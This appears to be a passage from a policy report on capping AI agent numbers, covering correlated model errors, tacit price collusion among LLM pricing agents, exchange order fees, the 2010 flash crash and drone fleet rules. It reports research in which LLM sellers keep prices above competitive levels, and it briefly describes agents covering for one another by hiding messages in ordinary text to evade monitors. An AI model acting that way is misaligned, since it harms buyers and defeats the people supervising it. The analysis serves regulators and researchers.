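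*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. This probably overstates the models' similarity, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have highly correlated errors because both calculations subtract the same outcome. All three models are also old now.

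#### What mixing models achieves

Two studies compare error correlations within and across model families (groups of related models, usually from one developer). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder set, it was 0.40 and 0.38. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a larger gap, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, when 15 open-weight models from five families judged whether claims were true. In a large fleet, the standard deviation of the failing fraction is proportional to the square root of the error correlation, r. Replacing models from one family with models from many families would therefore reduce that standard deviation by 3% to 15%. The reduction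 could be larger for a fleet that starts with a single model.

Gorbett and colleagues doubt that even their larger gap matters much. They calculate the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Using one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%. With another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse, 8.9% instead of 8.4%. Differences in accuracy mattered more, and individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

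This finding may not carry over to rare failures. Gorbett and colleagues' models erred often, so chance accounted for about half of the overlap. If two agents each fail 1% of the time, both would fail together by chance in only 0.01% of cases, and almost all joint failures would come from correlation. Reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 would then lower the probability of a joint failure from 0.37% to 0.27%, a drop of more than a quarter. It is unknown whether rare failures are as strongly correlated as errors on test questions.

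Correlation between pairs can also understate the risk that everything fails at once. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%, so the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high. With only 17 cases, the ratio could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.4. Some of the cases may also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause all 67 models to be marked wrong together. The same caution applies to the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. Still, two fleets with the same r can have very different chances of a total failure, so a designer should not treat the standard deviation as a worst case.

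These studies also measure only one kind of correlated failure, in which models give wrong answers to the same questions. Agents at work usually face different tasks, so the results are most relevant when many agents meet the same situation at once, such as a misleading news report or a malicious message sent to all of them. They have little bearing on outages. If one provider's servers go down or it releases a bad update, agents that run on another provider's model can carry on, however similar the two models' errors are. Mixing providers therefore protects a fleet well against one provider's breakdown, but much less against a situation that most models misread.

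### Finding out which kind of failure a fleet has

Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden common cause, a spreading fault and agents' reactions to one another can all produce the same pattern in aggregate figures, so the total number of failures does not show whether a fleet suffered a common shock or contagion. Logs of individual agents are more informative. In a common shock, agents that share a component tend to fail at nearly the same moment, whether or not they have ever been in contact. In contagion, a few agents fail first and failures then spread between agents that have been in contact. The operator can get stronger evidence by changing which agents can contact one another and checking whether the pattern of failures changes.

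To check for common shocks, an operator can list what its agents share, including models, login credentials and software updates, and work out how many agents would stop if each shared item failed. If a single update can stop all of them, a cap limits how many agents stop at once but does not make that failure less likely.

To test whether a cap reduces contagion, the operator can run the fleet at two sizes, as in the overload test, and count each agent's contacts. In the worked case, an agent has about five contacts in a fleet of 1,000 and two or three in a fleet of 500. If the operator instead counts five in the smaller fleet, R remains at 1.25 and a cap will not stop the fault from spreading.

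## Checking whether a cap reduces collusion

A cap can ease overload and sometimes stop contagion, but it can make collusion easier if the agents it removes belong to independent competitors. It is more likely to reduce collusion if the removed agents are copies controlled by one operator or vendor.

### The repeated-pricing condition

Suppose n sellers offer the same product, have the same costs, and reset their prices every period. If they all charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit M equally. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, but the others respond with a price war that wipes out everyone's profit from then on. Let δ be the value today of one dollar earned next period, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1.

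- Keeping the price high is worth M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/[n(1 − δ)].
- Undercutting is worth M now and nothing later.
- Keeping the price high pays if M/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Sellers | Required δ, identical products | Required δ, experimental market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With ten sellers, each gets a tenth of the profit by colluding but could take all of it for one period by undercutting the others. With two sellers, each gets half by colluding, so it has less to gain from undercutting and more to lose. A cap that cut the number of sellers from ten to two would therefore let much less patient sellers collude.

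The last column applies to a simulated market that economists often use to test pricing software. Its products differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts wins only some of its rivals' customers, and sellers still make some profit when they compete. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a more general condition for two sellers, which extends to any number of equal ones:

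δ ≥ (U − C)/(U − P)

Here U is the profit from undercutting for one period, C is the profit from colluding and P is the profit once everyone competes. With identical products, U is M, C is M/n and P is zero, so the result is again 1 − 1/n.

Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but not certain, and software can meet it easily. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller that changes its prices daily has a δ of about 0.99987, enough in theory to sustain collusion among some 7,500 sellers of an identical product. It is harder for sellers to settle on a high price without talking and to notice when somebody undercuts it. Keppo and colleagues also analyze the case where sellers miss some of the undercutting. If a seller notices its only rival's price cuts half the time instead of always, the required δ for identical products rises from 0.50 to 0.67, the same increase as from adding a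 third seller.

Removing sellers can raise prices even if nobody colludes. In the experimental market in Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the competitive price (the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone) is 1.33 with four sellers and 1.47 with two. A cap that removed two of the four sellers would therefore raise the competitive price by about 11%.

### What happened when researchers added sellers

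Calvano and colleagues (2020) ran an influential early test with Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which price is most profitable in each situation. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) recounts that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They answered a price cut with low prices of their own, then gradually raised them again. The result held when Calvano and colleagues changed the number of firms. But Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and competitors can exploit it, so few businesses seemed likely to use it.

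Language models can price above the competitive level without that training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate except through prices. Under one version of the instructions, the agents' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers repeated this with GPT-5.2 in 2026, profits ended about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Some of the agents' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war, and inserting such a plan into an agent's notes made the agent charge slightly more. All of these markets had two sellers, so the results can't be used to measure the effect of a cap.

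Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in a market from two to five, all copies of one DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They ran each market size ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. They counted prices as settled once all of them had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Price above competitive level | Share of possible profit gain | Rounds until prices settled |
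|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 91% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 57% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 36% | Never |

These percentages differ from the published ones because the table compares each market with its own competitive price, which falls as sellers enter. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and so report that prices were 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% too high. The profit column assumes that every seller charged the average price, with 0% for competitive profits and 100% for a monopolist's. Prices never settled with five sellers, so their figure is the lowest price in the final round, and a typical price would have been higher.

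On either measure, collusion weakened with four sellers and again with five, as theory predicts, but going from two sellers to three raised the average price. Three copies charged 2.00, the price a monopolist controlling all three would choose. The match may be partly luck, since 2.00 is an obvious round number for agents to settle on. A cap that cut the market from five sellers to two would have raised the average price by 19%, while one that cut it from three to two would have lowered it by 10%.

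#### Where the results conflict

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared two and three sellers in the same kind of market and found that the third seller did reduce collusion. The table gives the share of the possible profit gain that the sellers captured when all of them used the same model. The figures for two and three sellers come from Lee and Park, and those for four come from Lee.

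| Model | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | – | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | – | – | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | – | – | None |

In Lee and Park's tests, adding a third seller cut the gain by half or more for all three models. The three-seller averages come from only six runs each, and the runs varied widely. Most of the small open models they also tested set prices below the competitive level with both two and three sellers, so there was no collusion for a third seller to reduce.

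Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain in Lee's experiment, about twice as much as two copies did in Lee and Park's. The difference is probably due to the set-up. Lee's agents saw the last 20 periods of prices and kept short notes, whereas Lee and Park's saw only the previous period's prices and their own cumulative profit. An agent with a longer record can more easily tell a rival's steady policy from a single move. Lee and Park also averaged profits over all 300 rounds, including the early ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that a number of sellers found safe in one experiment will be safe for agents with different memories or instructions.

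A low profit gain also doesn't guarantee low prices. The GPT-5 nano agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The paper reports average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level with five firms, and found similar results in tests with six firms. Keppo and colleagues report 3% for five sellers, but correcting that figure to 15% removes most of the gap between the two studies. Closer agreement would mean little because the games are so different.

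#### A third seller that doesn't play along

The sellers in these tests were mostly copies of one another. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that two DeepSeek agents on their own raised their prices 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Garra then added a different kind of seller, which drew a random price each period, centred on the two-seller competitive price. The two agents' prices fell below the competitive level for the new market, to −37% on the same scale.

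A random third seller broke up collusion in Garra's market, but a third copy of the same model joined the collusion in Keppo and colleagues' market. The two experiments used different models, and Garra calls the results exploratory, with seven runs per condition. Still, the experiments suggest that having sellers that decide differently protects a market more than having a larger number of sellers.

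Garra also tried two measures that left the number of sellers alone. Warning the agents in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market cut the figure from 57% to 24%. Deducting expected damages from the profits of sellers that overcharged cut it to 8%. Keppo and colleagues found in a separate test that telling two GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely above cost. They caution that firms have little reason to give such an instruction and that authorities may be unable to verify it.

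### When only some sellers use an agent

A cap on pricing agents doesn't necessarily reduce the number of competing sellers, because a shop whose agent is excluded may keep setting prices by hand. In that case, the cap changes only how many sellers use software to set prices.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In local markets with two competing stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software caused the rise, a cap of one pricing agent in each such market would have prevented it. But the stations chose whether and when to adopt the software, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the rise. The finding also suggests that at least one seller in a larger market should go without the software, but it doesn't show whether one would be enough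 in a market of ten.

Lee also cites contrary evidence from Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them. A plausible reason is that the slower seller gains little from a price cut that its faster rival can match within minutes. A cap that gave agents to some sellers and left the rest to price by hand could create this imbalance.

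Results from experiments with unlike agents are just as mixed. Keppo and colleagues paired their language model with a Q-learning program. Prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level and never settled, because the program did not respond to the language model's attempts to hold prices steady. Smaller differences between agents had smaller effects on prices. When one agent was patient and the other maximized only immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two patient agents. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a smaller version barely changed the result, with prices 21% above the competitive level, because the larger model held a steady high price and the smaller one learned to follow.

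Collusion was harder to reduce with a newer model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Making one of them impatient reduced this markup to 36%, and hiding one agent's past prices from the other reduced it to 42%. Both prices were still above the monopoly price.

Lee's four-seller markets show that mixing vendors doesn't reliably reduce collusion either. Lee tested every pairing of two models, with two sellers on each, and one market in which each seller used a different model. On average, these mixed markets were no less collusive than uniform ones, where all four sellers used the same model. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, were more collusive than the uniform markets of their component models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive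 than the average uniform market. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling on a price, but prices can stay high without settling.

Lee also found that Claude and DeepSeek profited more than Gemini, the seller that led prices up. Gemini usually set the high price, and the other two charged a few cents less. A regulator that removed the seller with the highest price could leave the sellers that profit most in place.

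### When the agents are not independent rivals

So far, each agent has worked for a separate seller. The case for a limit is stronger when many agents share a vendor or an operator.

#### One vendor, many sellers

Suppose ten landlords compete in a town, and two software vendors each set rents for five of them. If each vendor maximises its clients' combined profit, the town effectively has two price-setters. With identical flats, the minimum δ for collusion falls from 0.90 to 0.50. If one vendor served all ten landlords, it could charge the monopoly rent directly, and their patience wouldn't matter as long as they all followed its prices.

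A cap on the total number of agents does little here. If the town allowed only six pricing agents, three from each vendor, those six flats would still have two price-setters. A share limit of two clients per vendor would create five price-setters and raise the required δ to 0.80. This calculation assumes that the vendors act independently, which is less certain if they build on models with correlated errors.

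Instead of pooling their clients' profits, vendors may give each client information about its competitors, which makes it easier to match a price rise or spot a price cut. The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted this information sharing. Keppo and colleagues say one of their experiments supports the government's theory: hiding one seller's past prices from its rival cut the excess price from 22% to 7%. But their agents saw only past prices, and a vendor may hold much more detailed data. Restricting that data would address the problem without reducing the number of agents.

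The law may have more difficulty with agents that learn to match prices on their own. Lee points out that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Two agents that have never communicated may not have made one. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning to companies not to adopt pricing software on the understanding that competitors will use it too and that it will help stabilise prices. Such an understanding could be evidence of coordination, but two shops that happen to choose the same model leave no evidence of this kind.

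#### One operator, many apparent sellers

A marketplace may list six sellers of a product when one company runs five of them, so only two firms compete. If the two share the market equally, the δ required for collusion is 0.50, compared with 0.83 for six independent sellers.

Limiting each operator to one selling agent would remove the four duplicates. It would not add a competitor, so the price might stay the same, but buyers and regulators could see how little competition there was. A limit per operator matters more if the marketplace also caps the total. With six places and no limit per operator, the company with five agents keeps out four potential rivals by filling places they could have taken.

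Duplicates can also help an operator deceive people. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats fraud as collusion when several agents use deception and impersonation to obtain money or sensitive information. Five fake customers praising the same investment are more persuasive than one. A limit on agents per operator would directly reduce this kind of fraud if the marketplace could tell who ran each account.

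#### Agents that cover for one another

Agents might also collude against the person or program that supervises them. Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination as one way agents could evade monitoring, for example by concealing messages in ordinary-looking text. They also warn that supervisors can become overloaded faster than people can step in.

A cap affects these two problems differently. Suppose that one agent breaks a rule and each of ten others independently reports it with probability 0.2. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a cap leaves only three others, the chance rises to 51%, which makes a cover-up easier. If the others are copies that all report or all stay silent together, the chance of silence is 80% with ten or with three, so removing copies doesn't make silence more likely. But a supervisor who can check 120 actions a day could check 40 from each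 of three agents, compared with 12 from each of ten. The designer has to weigh that extra attention against the loss of witnesses, which matters more when the witnesses are less alike.

### Whose number would fall?

To judge a proposed cap, a regulator can start by listing each pricing agent's owner, its vendor, whose profit it tries to maximise and which competitors' data it can access. Agents belong in the same group if they have the same owner or if one vendor sets their prices jointly. The number of groups is the number of independent rivals, which the regulator should estimate before and after the cap.

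How a cap allocates places can matter more than its size. Suppose four companies each run four pricing agents for the same kind of product, and the market caps agents at eight. If every company gives up two agents, four rivals remain and the required δ stays at 0.75. If places go to the first applicants and two companies fill all eight, only two rivals remain and the required δ drops to 0.50. If the companies without places can still sell by hand, they remain rivals, and the regulator has to check whether they can keep up with faster competitors.

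The regulator can check the estimate with a trial. It should record prices and costs before and during the cap, ideally in a similar uncapped market too, and track what buyers pay as well as any measure of collusion. In the experimental market, cutting the number of rivals from four to two raises the competitive price from 1.33 to 1.47. An analyst who compared prices only with the new competitive price would miss that increase, even though buyers would be paying it.

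Agents that share data or a model without joint pricing are harder to group. Their owners may be real competitors even if their prices move together. The regulator can look at how the agents respond when one seller cuts its price or when the vendor changes its software. Sellers may not know which of their rivals use the same vendor, so the regulator would probably need the vendors' client lists.

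## How stock exchanges limit automated orders

Stock and futures exchanges usually limit what each automated trader does and leave the number of traders open. They restrict the messages a trader sends (instructions to place, change or cancel an order), the positions traders build up, and how far prices can move before trading pauses. Charges for excessive orders go back at least to 2005, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced one, according to Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*

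One reason exchanges limit automated orders is overload. In 2009, India's National Stock Exchange found that some members were sending huge numbers of orders that rarely led to trades and slowed the system for everyone else. The other reason is the fear that automated traders will together cause a market crash.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, dropped by nearly 1,000 points and closed 348 points down, as reported in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the sequence that the two US market regulators established:

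- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for its shareholdings. The program aims to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- **2:32 to 2:45.** The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Some of the buyers sell shares at the same time to balance their purchases, which carries the fall into the stock market.
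- **2:45:28.** Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes and the E-mini soon begins to recover, but some individual shares and funds keep falling.
- **3:08.** Most prices are back near their earlier levels.

The E-mini lost 5.1% in 13 minutes and gained 6.4% in the next 23. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price.

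The regulators blamed a combination of the selling program, other trading algorithms and obscure ways of submitting orders, in an already volatile market. The program's speed mattered. MarketWatch reports that the same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. Because the program followed trading volume, it also sold faster as trading increased. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, its target would rise from 900 contracts a minute to 7,200, even if most of the extra volume came from other traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

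Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, made the crash worse but did not cause it. They tended to take the last contracts available at the best price just before it moved, which sped up the move. Only 16 of the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini that day belonged to high-frequency traders, but they accounted for about 29% of the volume. Together they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the fund's sale.

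A cap on the number of automated traders would have been a poor way to prevent this crash. One trader using one program triggered it, and a cap that allowed 17 high-frequency accounts would have changed nothing. A stricter cap might have removed some of the traders who sped up the fall, but also some of the buyers who absorbed the first sales.

### Throttles, delays and position limits

A message throttle limits how fast a trader can send messages over a connection to an exchange, much as websites limit automated visitors. The exchange rejects or delays any messages above the limit. The total load also depends on the number of connections, so a throttle guarantees that the exchange won't be overloaded only if the exchange also caps that number or reduces each trader's allowance as more join.

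Some exchanges delay orders instead. IEX, an American exchange, holds each order for 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. The evidence on such delays is mixed. Aggarwal and colleagues cite two analyses of a delay on the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha. One found worse trading conditions there and on rival exchanges. The other found slightly better conditions but a large loss of business for TSX Alpha.

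Position limits address a different danger, the size of traders' holdings. India's exchange has a market-wide position limit for each stock's derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the stock's price), based on how many of the stock's shares outside investors hold. This kind of limit restricts the total position, regardless of how many traders hold it.

### The order-to-trade ratio

The order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders a trader sends divided by the number of trades that result. Exchanges generally count changes and cancellations as well as new orders. A trader that sends 30,000 messages and completes 100 trades has a ratio of 300:1. A trader whose ratio exceeds a set threshold usually pays a fee on each extra message. In 2013, India also barred traders with a daily ratio above 500:1 from the first 15 minutes of the next day's trading.

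The ratio is a poor measure of the load on the exchange. A firm that sends a million messages and completes 20,000 trades has a ratio of 50:1 and would pay nothing under any of the thresholds described below, while a firm that sends 1,000 messages and completes five trades has a ratio of 200:1 and could owe a fee. A thousand firms could also overload the system together while each stays just under the threshold.

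Regulators often suspect that traders with high order-to-trade ratios are manipulating the market. In spoofing, for example, a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. But market makers, who offer to both buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices, also have high ratios. When news arrives, they must update their offers quickly or lose money to faster traders. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) cites data from Nasdaq's Nordic exchange in which market makers sent more than 80% of all high-frequency orders. A fee on high ratios is therefore likely to affect them first.

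### What happened in four countries

Economists have measured how such fees affect liquidity, or how easily people can trade without moving the price. Two common measures are the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and depth (the amount on offer at or near those prices). A narrow spread and high depth make trading cheaper.

| Market and start date | Messages that counted | Where the charge began | Change in messages | Change in liquidity |
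|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, October 2009 | All orders for derivatives | Above a daily ratio | Ratio down about 16% | Better |
| Italy, April 2012 | All orders | Above 100:1 each day | Ratio down to 10:1 or less | Depth down 20% to 30% |
| Canada, April 2012 | All messages, with exemptions for registered market makers | First message | Down about 30% | Spread up 9% |
| India, July 2012 | Algorithmic orders more than 1% from the last price | Above a daily ratio | No clear change in ratio | Little change |
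| Oslo, September 2012 | Mainly orders changed or cancelled within a second | Above 70:1 each month | Ratio down, mostly before the fee | Largely unchanged |

#### Oslo

*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017) examines the Oslo exchange's fee of 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each message above 70 per trade. The exchange did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or size. Without these exemptions, a trader who sent 30,000 messages and made 100 trades in a month would owe 1,150 kroner. If 25,000 of those messages were exempt, the remaining 5,000 would amount to 50 per trade, and the trader would owe nothing.

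The average ratio, counting all messages, was 24.4 in autumn 2011, 17.3 in spring 2012 and 16.7 in autumn 2012, after the fee began. Most of the drop came before the exchange announced the fee, and the small drop from spring to autumn 2012 could be chance. That later drop was clearer among the largest companies, from 27.8 to 20.3. Traders with very high ratios in May also had much lower ones in September, although extreme values often move back towards the average without any intervention.

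Average spreads hardly changed between spring and autumn, and depth rose by 9%. These before-and-after figures are less reliable because the exchange also shortened its trading day by an hour in the month it introduced the fee. Jørgensen and colleagues also compared shares with high and low order-to-trade ratios, and compared Oslo with the largest rival market for each share. They found no harm from the fee in either comparison.

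#### Italy

The Milan exchange charged one cent for each order above 100 per trade, with higher rates above 500 and 1,000 orders per trade. It counted every order and calculated the ratio of orders to trades daily, so a firm could not offset a high ratio on one day with a low ratio on another. Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from five other European countries, for two months before and two months after the fee began.

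Relative to the comparison shares, depth fell by 20% at the best prices and by 30% across the five best price levels. Among the larger companies, depth at the best prices fell by about 40%. The price also moved about 45% further over ten trades, which makes large purchases and sales more expensive. Spreads did not change relative to the other countries, although Jørgensen and colleagues write that Friederich and Payne found a 15% rise. Liquidity also fell when Friederich and Payne combined all the exchanges where the shares traded, so traders had not simply moved their orders elsewhere.

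The harm may not have lasted. Aggarwal and colleagues cite Capelle-Blancard (2017), who found no significant effect on liquidity or volatility in Italy over a longer period.

#### Canada

Canada's market regulator began charging for every message, with no threshold, to recover part of its costs. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared trading in 248 companies in March and April 2012 and found that total messages fell by about 30% and spreads widened by 9%. About 82% of the messages came from 94 of the 3,516 trader IDs, and these traders mostly posted offers that others could accept.

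Large institutions paid more to trade immediately, while small investors paid about the same. Both groups lost more when they left an offer open and the price then moved against them. The comparison had no unaffected market as a control, so other events in April could explain some of the change. But Malinova and colleagues cite later work that found a similar rise in spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange over 19 months.

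#### India

India's exchange introduced its first fee in October 2009 to relieve its overloaded system. The fee covered all orders for derivatives but none for shares. Aggarwal and colleagues compared futures on 39 companies' shares with the shares of 39 similar companies that had no futures. The average ratio of orders to trades for futures fell by 4.2, from 25.8 before the fee. Spreads on the futures narrowed by nearly a third, and depth rose by about 15%. Some of the activity moved to the shares of the same 39 companies, where the ratio rose from about 1.3 to 1.6.

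The national regulator, worried about the growth of algorithmic trading, introduced the second fee in July 2012. The fee applied only to algorithmic orders priced more than 1% away from the last trade and exempted official market makers. Traders moved their orders inside the 1% band, and the share outside it fell by 13 percentage points, but the overall ratio did not fall. The spread on futures narrowed, but no other measure of their liquidity improved significantly.

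### Why the results differ

Aggarwal and colleagues contrast a fee on all orders, which worked in 2009, with a selective fee, which did little in 2012. Coverage can't fully explain the difference, because Italy's fee also covered all orders and market depth fell there. The results make more sense when one considers which traders' orders disappeared.

In India in 2009, ratios fell most among a mixed group of small investors and informal fund managers. Institutions and firms trading their own money did not significantly change theirs. After the fee, traders who supplied offers lost less to better-informed or faster traders, and firms trading their own money gained most. The exchange was also congested, so removing unproductive orders probably made it easier for everyone else to update theirs. In Canada, by contrast, the traders who cut back were mostly those who supplied offers, and the same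 probably happened in Italy.

Oslo's exemptions protected market makers. If the price rises by one, a market maker offering to buy at 99 and sell at 101 might move its offers to 100 and 102. The new buying price is better, so that update does not count. The new selling price is worse, so that update counts only if the old offer had been open for less than a second. A market maker that keeps the same spread therefore has at most half of its updates counted. India's 2012 exemption also protected orders near the current price, but it was so easy to satisfy that traders could keep sending as many messages as before.

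The size of the fees only partly explains their effect. Canada's fee was about $0.00022 per message in April 2012, or $55 a day for a trader sending 250,000 messages. But traders did not know the rate in advance, because it depended on how many messages everyone else sent, and Malinova and colleagues think this uncertainty made traders cautious. Italy capped its fee at €1,000 per firm per day, so a firm that reached the cap could send more orders that day at no extra charge. Order-to-trade ratios still fell sharply, perhaps because firms feared that the regulator would impose something harsher.

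These explanations are tentative because the markets differed in their traders, technology and competition as well as their fees, and nobody has tried the Oslo design in Milan. An exchange that wants fewer messages should at least find out who sends them before setting a threshold, and publish the fee in advance.

### Circuit breakers and the EU rules

A circuit breaker acts on prices instead of messages. It can be a trading halt, which stops trading for a time, or a price collar, which rejects trades outside a permitted price range while other trading continues. Prices are compared with a reference price, which can be static, such as the price at the morning auction, or dynamic, such as the price of the last trade.

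Using both static and dynamic limits catches slow slides as well as sudden jumps. Suppose a share opens at 100, with a static limit of 10% and a dynamic limit of 3%. A sudden trade at 95 would breach only the dynamic limit. If the price instead fell in steps of 1%, it would breach only the static limit, once it dropped below 90.

EU law requires trading venues to be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply. After the 2022 energy crisis, lawmakers extended this duty to emergencies and told national authorities to step in if a venue fails to act. Exchanges must also have systems to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. Friederich and Payne quote this requirement from a draft of MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading venues, and the final law kept it.

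The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, proposed more detailed rules on circuit breakers in April 2025. Its *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) would normally require venues to have both static and dynamic breakers. A venue could use just one type if it showed its national authority that one was enough. Venues would have to set the limits according to how easily each product trades and how much its price usually varies, and review their method at least once a year.

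Some respondents objected that bond prices form mainly outside trading venues, so a large move on a venue is often harmless. In response, ESMA allowed venues without a central order book or periodic auctions to constrain trading in other ways. It sent the draft to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the Commission had three months to decide whether to endorse it. The existing standards and guidelines apply until the new rules take effect.

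A halt on one exchange may push trading onto another. When an important market halts trading, EU law therefore requires it to notify the authorities, who then decide whether other venues should halt too. The flash crash showed why halts may need to be coordinated, since some shares kept falling after trading in the E-mini paused.

### Have crashes become rarer?

None of the four national studies answers this. They measure liquidity and everyday volatility for one to five months before and after a change, which is too short a period to count events as rare as crashes. Volatility in Indian futures fell after the 2009 fee, but a market can be calmer on ordinary days and still crash.

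Order-to-trade fees also miss some of the most dangerous orders. A single huge order that executes at once can produce many trades from one message, so its order-to-trade ratio is very low. India's exchange had a crash in October 2012, three months after its second fee began, when a trader entered an order by mistake. The fund's selling program in 2010 probably had a modest ratio too, because its purpose was to trade.

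The E-mini's price fell fastest as buy orders ran out, which suggests that a fee that reduces depth, as Italy's did, could make a market more fragile. Fewer algorithms would not necessarily make it safer either. Boehmer and Shankar (2014), cited by Aggarwal and colleagues, found that algorithmic trading lowered the overall probability of shocks across the Indian market.

The best-known evidence for circuit breakers is the five-second pause in 2010, after which the E-mini stabilised. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses over fees, taxes or limits on high-frequency traders. They argue that a pause followed by an auction gives buyers time to return and makes traders supply offers together instead of racing one another. But the 2010 pause was a single event, and the price might have recovered without it. Better evidence would need records of many halts and of similar price falls without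 a halt. ESMA's draft would supply some of these records by requiring venues to publish information each year on how their circuit breakers were triggered.

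## How drone rules limit fleets and airspace

US rules limit the number of drones per pilot, and a proposed rule would also limit the number per company, but neither limits the total number in the air. The European Union comes closer to such a limit because it requires authorisation for every drone flight in designated airspace.

### One pilot, one drone

Part 107, the main US rule for commercial drones under 55 pounds, dates from 2016. It lets a pilot fly only one drone at a time and requires the pilot to keep it in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airspace, can waive either requirement for operators that show they can fly safely without it. Drone light shows depend on such waivers because one pilot may use a computer to direct hundreds of drones.

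A limit on how many drones each pilot may fly restricts a fleet's size by raising its wage bill. At one drone per pilot, 100 drones in the air need 100 pilots. If a waiver allows 20 drones per pilot, five pilots are enough, and most of the wage cost that had kept the fleet small disappears.

From 2020 to 2023, operators petitioned to let one person control two, three or five drones, mostly for spraying, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association (2025), which represents crop-spraying businesses. Flights beyond the pilot's sight have also become common. Furchtgott-Roth (2025), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation writing in a personal capacity, counts 665 Part 107 waivers for them. Some waivers for police and fire services apply nationwide and set no fleet limit, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*.

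### Permits and certificates

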